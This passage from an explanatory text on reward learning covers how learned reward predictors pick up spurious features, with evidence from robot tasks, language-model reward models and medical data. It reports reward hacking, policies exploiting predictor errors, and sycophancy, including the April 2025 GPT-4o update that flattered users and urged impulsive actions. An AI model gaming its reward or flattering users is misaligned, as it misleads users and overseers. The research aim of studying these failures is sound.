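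| All inputs visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looks better than the smaller one on the preference data, and noisy labels look better than perfect ones, but both rankings reverse on the states from policy training. The reversal is clearer for network size, as the difference due to noise is small. Hiding the food gives a large distance on both sets of states, so this fault would have been visible before policy training.

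EPIC can measure a predictor's error only if the true reward is available. If nobody can write down the true reward, an engineer could still use EPIC to compare two learned predictors, but a large distance between them would not show which one is wrong.

### Inspecting the predictor

A *saliency map* shows how much the predicted reward would change if each input changed slightly. In the feeding robot's map, the effect of moving the spoon forward should have switched from positive to negative at the mouth, but it stayed positive throughout. In Reacher, joint speed had only a small effect per unit, so Tien and colleagues also plotted how widely each input varied during a trajectory. Joint speed varied so much that it still produced a large change in predicted reward.

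This test needs no labels, but the person reading the map must know what it should look like. The map also covers only the trajectories she feeds into the predictor. If she had examined only spoons in front of the mouth, the signed distance would have looked correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), which Tien and colleagues followed in making their maps, warns that such methods can create a false sense of security because they may miss a fault.

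### Training a second agent on the finished reward

Usually, the agent that supplies the trajectories for labelling also trains on the predictor, so the predictor may seem sound if this agent does well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports a stricter test, in which the researchers stopped updating the predictor and trained a new agent on it from scratch. An earlier Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues included a short test of the same kind.

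In HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the first agent trained longer between rounds, it earned more true reward, but new agents trained on its finished predictor earned less. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning, with five new agents per run.

They suggest that the labelled data explains this. When the first agent trained for 8 million steps, most of the labelled segments showed good running. When it trained for 1 million, the segments covered the range from bad to good more evenly. A new agent starts with clumsy movements, and a predictor fitted mostly to good running has little information about which of these are an improvement. The first agent did not depend on the final predictor to learn to run, because it could already run by the time that predictor was produced.

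With at least 7,140 comparisons, Tien and colleagues' predictor for the same task ranked the expert correctly or, at worst, scored the two policies about equally. They deliberately included behaviour ranging from random to expert in their data. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a predictor meant for new agents needs data from poor behaviour as well as good.

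A smaller experiment in the *Fragility* paper used two rooms joined by a doorway, with reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent usually stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room. The fitted network gave some outer states high rewards by accident, and some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging the outputs of five networks lowered these erroneous rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the one that had supplied its data. Averaging barely changed the first agent's performance, so testing that agent alone would not have revealed the benefit.

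Averaging works here because the networks' errors differ in the outer room. It probably would not have helped the feeding robot, since five networks trained on examples with the spoon in front of the mouth could all learn the signed distance.

### Changing one feature at a time

Engineers can construct unusual states instead of waiting for a policy to reach them. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) does this to test policies. It selects states that the agent rates more highly than any state it could move to next, such as arriving at a taxi passenger's destination. It then changes one feature and keeps only the edited states that the agent has visited at most once.

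The policy and others trained on different subsets of the features each run for a few steps from every edited state. If they all fail, the edit may have made the task impossible. If the original policy fails and another does much better, the original probably relies on a correlation that the edit broke.

In Gajcin and Dusparic's taxi task, a description of the passenger usually indicates the destination. They trained a policy to use the description and ignore the destination, and the test flagged 4 of the 16 selected states, one for each place where the taxi could drop the passenger off. In a traffic task, the policy copied the car in front and ignored the traffic light. The test flagged one of two states, the one in which the car in front drove through a red light. Gajcin and Dusparic planted both faults and selected the alternative feature sets by hand, so we cannot tell from these results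 how often the method would find an unexpected fault.

A similar test for a reward predictor would take less work, because engineers could edit a state and read the predicted reward without running a policy. Moving the spoon from ten centimetres in front of the mouth to ten centimetres behind it would have exposed the feeding robot's fault. But somebody has to think of that edit and know that the reward should not increase.

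### Keeping the policy near its data

Since the predictors failed in unfamiliar states, one possible remedy is to penalise the policy for visiting them. Tien and colleagues used a form of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how far the policy's states had moved from the preference data. The KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In Feeding, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when they hid the food and to 13.2 when the labels were noisy. However, it is an imperfect warning sign, because noisy labels gave a slightly smaller divergence than perfect ones with the large Reacher dataset.

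They then subtracted an estimate of this divergence from the learned reward. The estimate came from a second neural network, which they had trained to distinguish states and actions in the preference data from those that came up during policy training. They tried four strengths of penalty and found that performance got worse. They attribute this to the agent exploiting errors in the second network as well.

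This network did not change while the new policy trained. It had presumably learned to recognise the unusual states of an earlier policy, and the new policy could reach other states that neither network had been trained on. The failure is therefore evidence against this kind of estimated penalty, but Tien and colleagues expect that other ways of applying a penalty may work. The pessimism rule in the theory section needs no second learned network, but it requires knowing how often the data-collection policy took each action.

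### New labels from the latest policy

In theory, repeated labelling should correct a predictor's overestimates, and Tien and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment. They started from an ordinary fixed dataset, predictor and policy. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the original trajectories. They then trained the predictor and the policy a little further on the enlarged dataset.

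The predictor's test error remained very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is a serious difficulty for the theoretical argument, since the new comparisons should have included the behaviour that the predictor overrated. Perhaps the policy moved from one overestimate to another before new labels could correct the first, or perhaps each round of further training was too short to change what the network had already learned. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also drew its comparisons from whatever the latest policy did, without seeking out those about which the predictor was uncertain.

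### Asking about uncertain comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing better preference questions helps when the trajectories are fixed. They built six grid tasks with planted spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and is calm when the agent stops. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success. But a policy trained to keep the water calm can do so by stopping anywhere. The environment is the same in training and testing, so the shift in the data comes entirely from the new policy's behaviour.

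Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. IMPEC uses a network that represents uncertainty about its own weights, and selects the trajectory whose place in the ranking, once known, should reduce that uncertainty most. A labeller then compares this trajectory with a few others until its place is clear. If there are no ties or errors, ranking 100 trajectories this way takes at most 573 comparisons and yields labels for all 4,950 pairs.

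Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with standard training and with two other ways of choosing questions. *Information gain* selects single pairs whose answers should reduce uncertainty most, and *volume removal* selects pairs that should rule out the most candidate reward functions. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Task | Standard | IMPEC | Information gain | Volume removal |
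|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 14.7 ± 8.4 |
| Water, moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 6.0 |
| Water, lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 9.8 ± 9.4 |
| Goal usually in one place | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 |
| Key usually yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 1.5 |
| Door usually in the upper wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 |

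The averages depend mainly on how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. IMPEC did best in the first five tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Information gain on single pairs did worse than standard training in four of the six tasks, so asking about uncertain pairs is not reliably helpful by itself. One wrong answer can also misplace a trajectory in the ranked list and produce many wrong labels, but these experiments used little noise.

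### When the pool lacks the decisive state

Choosing which states to label by uncertainty can also favor states that don't matter. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study a fixed pool of states in which each label is a reward for one state and action, not a preference. They prove a bound on regret with two parts. The first depends only on the pool, so labels can reduce only the second, which depends on the predictor's uncertainty in the states that the best policy would visit.

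The SURE method uses the current policy as a guide because nobody knows the best policy in advance. It favours states where the predictor is uncertain and from which the current policy tends to reach states with high estimated value. To avoid relying too heavily on estimates that may be wrong, it also gives some weight to how often each state appears in the data.

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of states each method had to label to reach 95% of the return available when every state has a label. In a large maze, SURE needed labels for 0.15% of states, compared with 2.88% for random selection, 2.79% for uncertainty alone and 2.51% for reachability alone. In HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.71%, 7.06%, 2.49% and 4.10%, in the same order. All figures are averages over 50 trials. The tasks had no planted spurious feature, so the results show that SURE needs fewer labels, but not that it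 corrects a predictor that has learned the wrong feature.

Their theory is more informative about that problem. They note that if the best policy uses a *feature direction* missing from the pool, no choice of labels can recover it. A feature direction is a combination of features that can vary, such as "roasts its own beans but has no chalkboard".

The newcomer's cafés illustrate this. Suppose every café in her pool has both features, which gives each one the feature vector $\phi=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, scaled to length 1. The canal café has only the first feature, so its vector is $(1,0)$. For a linear predictor with a standard penalty on large weights, Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty about a café by

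$$\sigma^2=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi,\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers the labelled cafés and the penalty has strength 1. After $n$ labels, the uncertainty about another café with both features is $1/(1+n)$, which approaches 0. For the canal café, it is

$$\sigma^2=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1+n)}.$$

This starts at 1 and never falls below 1/2, even with a million labels. The newcomer can tell from the predictor's uncertainty estimate that the canal café is a problem, but cannot solve it by scoring more cafés from the pool.

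### Adding information from outside the pool

One solution is to ask people about hypothetical trajectories. According to *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, Reddy and colleagues used a model of the environment to generate varied trajectories, which people then scored. This can supply decisive states that no policy has visited, but the model must correctly predict what would happen in them.

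Another solution is to ask people why they prefer one trajectory over another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a large box. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the labels don't show whether the person cares about size or colour. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", that reason supplies the missing information, and nobody has to find a large blue box.

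Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a vector $\phi$ and uses a fixed language model to turn the stated reason into another vector, $\psi$. It splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the first part account for the preference. One version of the method also pushes the two trajectories toward equal reward from the remainder. The other only requires the first part to account for more of the difference than the remainder does.

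Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the data shift, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. These are the largest improvements, so typical ones may be smaller. To test robustness to spurious features, they paired colour with size in the training data of a simulated robot task and then swapped the colours.

The stated reason does not fully remove the ambiguity, because the network that produces $\phi$ still has to learn which trajectories involve a large box. If every large box in training is red, the network can fit the stated reasons perfectly by using colour to identify large boxes. It needs other evidence to separate size from colour, such as other tasks in which people give the same reason for choosing boxes of different colours.

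## Evidence from language-model reward models

In the robot tasks, researchers could compare a learned reward with the true one. Nobody has a formula for how good an answer is, so studies of language models look for errors in cases where it is clear which answer is better.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the partial answer, and the action is the next token. The reward predictor, called a reward model in this field, usually scores only the finished answer, and engineers fit it to preferences between answers to the same prompt. The data-collection policy is whatever wrote those answers, usually an earlier version of the language model. A decisive case is a pair in which the worse answer has a surface trait that the better one lacks, such as a long wrong answer and a short correct one. Such pairs are rare if the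 earlier model's better answers also tend to be longer.

### A small preference for length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced response length through the whole RLHF process on three datasets. WebGPT has human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with machine-generated labels.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
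|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Predictor's accuracy on test pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of predicted reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, length was a weak guide to the raters' choices but accounted for much of the variation in predicted reward. A predictor that used length alone would match the raters' choices on only 55.7% of the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a fixed bonus of $\ln(0.557/0.443)\approx0.23$ for the longer answer. Although this bonus is small, a policy that maximises reward will produce longer answers if that is the easiest way to raise its score.

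The predictors learned little from most pairs and gave them close to even odds. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The image classifiers that learned a simple feature and neglected complex ones had a similar fault.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the predictor with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated raters may favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length formula did and won only 48% of the time.

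Researchers tried to remove the length correlation from the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between answer length and predicted reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the predictor's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing one trait in the data does not guarantee that a predictor will ignore it.

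### From rewarding length to penalising it

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer predictors in *One Bias After Another*, four of them close to the state of the art. They used school mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can check. For each problem they had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length (both averaged under 190 words) and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words. A predictor that judged only correctness would rank the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

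The oldest predictor performed at chance on answers of ordinary length but usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer predictors had the opposite bias, and padding a correct answer made them more likely to rank it below a shorter wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

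The size and even the sign of the length bias depend on the test. One of the predictors that penalised padding still had a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length across a broad benchmark. This may be because longer answers in a mixed collection are also better. Only pairs of answers that differ in length but not in correctness can separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the predictor's internal activations separately over padded and concise answers, took the difference between the averages as the "length direction", and removed the component along it from each new answer's activations. They tested this with *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the predictor picks the one with the highest predicted reward. With 64 answers per mathematics question, the average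 size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. This suggests that the predictors did have a length bias, but that it reduced accuracy only slightly on this task.

### Traits that raters like

If raters prefer length itself, a predictor that rewards length represents their preferences correctly. Length is spurious, as the term is used here, only if it accompanies something else they prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases for five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

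Researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one trait, then rewrite the result to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, cancels most side effects of rewriting. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward predictors.

People liked lists. The predictors scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. In the training data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had it. Jargon probably accompanied something the raters valued, such as expertise, which would make it a spurious feature. More decisive pairs could train a predictor to ignore jargon, but they would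 only confirm the preference for lists. For an engineer who thinks lists serve readers badly, the problem is the labels or the choice of raters.

The length result applies only to padding, because the rewrites lengthened answers with redundant phrases. People may dislike padding and still prefer an answer that is long because it contains more information.

Very few examples can create a formatting bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward predictor became strongly biased when less than 1% of its preference data was biased, and that best-of-N selection and further training then exploited this bias. One likely reason is that few ordinary pairs differ in a trait such as emoji use, so a small number of biased pairs can supply most of the evidence about that trait.

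### Agreement with a mistaken user

Agreement with the user is harder to classify. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each predictor could answer correctly on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The predictors favoured the suggested answer 23.7% to 63.3% of the time when it was wrong, and 60.2% to 99.6% of the time when it was right.

Removing an "agreement direction" did not repair this, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. If users' suggestions in the training data were often right, agreement was real evidence of a good answer, and a predictor needs to combine it with what it has learned about the subject. Raters may also simply enjoy agreement. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward predictors favoured the more agreeable answer about as often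 as people did. Language models used as judges favoured it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation increases *sycophancy*, defined as agreement with a user's false belief. The usual training objective is reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

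Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those answers and $m_0$ its average over the rest. Training then changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. For small $\beta$, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. For large $\beta$, a few answers with very high reward can dominate the average. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief.

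An invented example shows how a test with weak optimisation can mislead. Suppose 70% of the starting model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 1, 27% agree clumsily and get 0, and 3% agree charmingly and get 5. Agreeing answers have an average reward of 0.5, so the predictor seems to favour correction. Best-of-4 selection lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 12%, but best-of-64 raises it to 86%, because 64 attempts usually include at least one charming answer.

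Shapira and colleagues found that answers that agreed with the user often received higher average rewards, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They trace the difference in reward to bias in the raters' preferences. Where that bias is the source, the predictor has learned the labels correctly, and the fault is closer to a misspecified reward than to a spurious correlation.

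### Reweighting old comparisons

Training also makes the language model's answers less like those its reward predictor learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the starting model's answers do not guarantee accurate predictions for the later ones. As in the corridor example, when no available predictor is exactly right, the best fit depends on which policy supplied the data.

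They propose refitting the predictor to the old pairs with *importance weighting*, the kind of reweighting that Agarwal and Zhang apply to candidate policies. For a pair of answers $a$ and $b$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}.$$

These weights vary widely for long texts. If each of a pair's two answers has 50 tokens and the current model is 10% more likely to write each token, the pair's weight is about 13,800. A handful of pairs would then determine the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. Even a pair that has become $10^{50}$ times less likely keeps a weight of 0.89.

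The full method still did better than ordinary training. In a summarisation task with a model of one billion parameters, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. But the method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage of training stays close to the previous stage instead of the original model. A separate experiment, with one run per setting, isolates that change:

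| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty and the original predictor | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came without refitting the predictor, and the win rate showed no steady trend as the power increased from 0.001 to 0.03. These results support the training procedure, but they are weak evidence that reweighting old comparisons corrects a predictor. Stronger evidence comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used the full weights and the policy came close to the best one in three rounds.

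Another limitation is that both win rates measure a model's preferences rather than people's. To avoid paying people, Ackermann and colleagues treated a larger reward predictor as the source of true preferences. It belongs to the same Skywork family as the predictors that Bharadwaj and colleagues found to favor vagueness and jargon. The method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano was both labeller and judge, but GPT-4.1 nano is also a model.

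### New answers and new labels

Fresh labels on the current model's answers would supply the missing evidence directly. Ackermann and colleagues describe this option as costly and slow, and they tested only a cheaper substitute, RLP-SPG, which collects new answers from the current model but gives them synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, including the summarisation task above, where it scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%. New answers apparently help little without reliable new judgements, though the researchers used their own version of RLP-SPG because they found no public one.

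*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting the reward predictor to the current model's answers throughout training made training faster and increased the policy's true reward on a separate test set.

Another common proposal is to average an ensemble of predictors, which helped in the two-room task. Fein and colleagues point out that ensembles restrain rewards in general but cannot identify and remove a particular spurious feature. Suppose five predictors fitted to the same pairs all give padding an unearned bonus of 0.2, and each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to about 0.22 but leaves the bonus at 0.2.

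### Writing the missing pairs

Engineers can also write decisive pairs themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated trait is labeled as worse, and then trained the predictor further. On pairs of this kind, its rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its general accuracy changed little. These labels make sense only for traits that people don't want. Labeling answers with lists as worse, for example, would teach the predictor to contradict its raters.

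This approach requires a list of suspect traits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the traits that should matter. Its method, called Crome, uses a language model to name qualities such as factual accuracy and to rewrite answers so that one quality is better or worse. Each rewritten answer is paired with its original to form a new pair in which the better answer is known.

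A rewrite that improves clarity may also change length, so Crome adds a second kind of pair. It takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the predictor should not favour one for its style. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],\qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

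where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two predicted rewards. The loss is smallest when $\Delta=0$.

An earlier method, *RRM* (2024), also uses answers from other prompts to balance superficial traits between winning and losing answers. The table compares Bradley–Terry predictors built on the same nine-billion-parameter model by their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners.

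| Predictor | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's advantage over RRM is mostly in safety. Of six combinations of base model and predictor type, Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five and on hard chat in three.

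Srivastava and colleagues also reworded the test pairs without changing their meaning. Accuracy in one of their comparisons fell by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so both predictors still relied heavily on features that should not matter. In best-of-32 selection, Crome's choices beat the standard predictor's 44.8% of the time and lost 21.9%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged these matchups, and its judgments are weak evidence about biases that language models share.

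Other researchers try to build the separation into the predictor itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) targets spurious correlations such as those with length and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the predictor's internal representation into causal factors, which should be enough to predict reward, and non-causal factors. As with the robot that had to pick up the large box, this split requires some evidence about which factors are causal.

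### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Making users' approval part of the reward can make a model sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version three days later.

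The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

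Changing the weights of reward signals can reverse what training encourages, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 for endorsing a false belief and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, endorsing the belief changes the total reward by −0.4. If the primary signal has 60%, the change is +0.2.

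OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favourable results. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If those ratings favour agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. The robot predictors had a similar advantage when their test trajectories had the same gaps as their training trajectories.

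OpenAI's account is good evidence that favourable user ratings can coexist with behaviour the developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence about what caused that behaviour. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says each change "may have played a part", and reports no experiment that removes the thumbs signal while keeping the rest of the update.

It is also unclear whether agreement was a spurious feature. It was if users rewarded helpful answers that also happened to be agreeable. But users may have rewarded agreement for its own sake, in which case the signal recorded their reactions correctly and the mistake was to treat those reactions as the goal. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), is closer to this second explanation, since OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Asking users to rate matched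 answers that differ only in how much they agree with the user would help distinguish the two explanations, and asking again some days later would show whether their approval lasted.

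## Evidence from medicine, automated decisions and human learners

Hospitals, courts and lenders also fit predictors to the results of their own decisions. They collect these data while treating patients or deciding cases, and nobody deliberately adds a spurious feature to them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The project's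 researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

The warning came from a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This contradicts medical knowledge but matched the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

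The data-collection policy here was how doctors assigned treatment, and the predicted outcome was death. The records contained few of the decisive cases, asthmatic patients who received ordinary care.

Unlike the rooster, which had no effect on the sunrise, asthma did affect survival, because it led to intensive care that saved lives. The model therefore correctly estimated $P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})$ under the doctors' usual policy, but someone deciding on treatment needs $P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},do(\text{ordinary care}))$. The association depends on the policy that produced it, as with policy confounding in the mazes.

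### Why the test set favours the wrong answer

Ordinary testing would not expose this error. Suppose, using invented figures, that asthmatic patients with pneumonia die in 5% of cases with intensive care and 25% with ordinary care, and that 90% of them get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 7%. If an engineer sets aside a random sample of the records to test her model, the patients in it will have had about the same mix of treatments, so about 7% of them will have died too.

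| Predicted death rate for asthmatic patients | Mean squared error on held-out records | Mean squared error if all get ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.065 | 0.220 |
| 25% | 0.098 | 0.188 |

The prediction that is correct for ordinary care does worse on the held-out records. The general difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

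Which prediction is better depends on how it will be used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what share of patients will die under their usual care, so 7% is the right figure for them.

### Reading the model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. They had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 features for each. The model predicts the probability of death, $p$, from

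$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features. The model used only ten pairs, so a doctor can look at every curve and see how much each value adds to the risk. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

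Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these other conditions also got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the same pattern for heart disease. It adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody noticed because they did not appear in the readable rules of the time. The team already knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but had rejected the network because it might contain similar errors they did not know about.

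To repair the readable model, a doctor can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it wrongly treats asthma as harmless, and the data provide little basis for deciding how high the redrawn curve should be. Removing asthma from the inputs and refitting the model could be worse. Caruana and colleagues note that the curves change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature. Wheezing is also among the 46 features, so the refitted model might attribute part of the pattern to wheezing instead.

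The records show that the pattern existed and that several kinds of model learned it, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Caruana (2017) notes that people with asthma also tend to seek medical help sooner. If early help explains part of their low death rate, that part would remain with ordinary care. Assigning treatments at random would separate the effect of treatment from the effect of seeking help early, but it would usually be unethical.

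### Outcomes that nobody observes

Every patient in the pneumonia data had a recorded outcome, although treatment had changed some of those outcomes. In other settings, the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a defendant who goes home can fail to return to court. The data therefore contain *selective labels*, meaning outcomes only for the people a decision-maker approved.

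Suppose 100 defendants have identical case records. A judge releases 60 because they have relatives in the courtroom, and jails the other 40. Six of the released defendants fail to return. A model without data on the relatives will predict a 10% risk for all 100. This prediction will look accurate on held-out records, because they also contain outcomes only for released defendants. If 20 of the jailed defendants would have failed to return, the true rate is 26%. The records are consistent with any rate from 6%, if none of the 40 would have failed to return, to 46%, if all of them would have.

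*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for cases where the decision-maker had information that is missing from the data. It obtains single values only under stronger assumptions. One is that people with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not those outcomes were observed. Another, a coverage requirement, is that every kind of person had some chance of approval.

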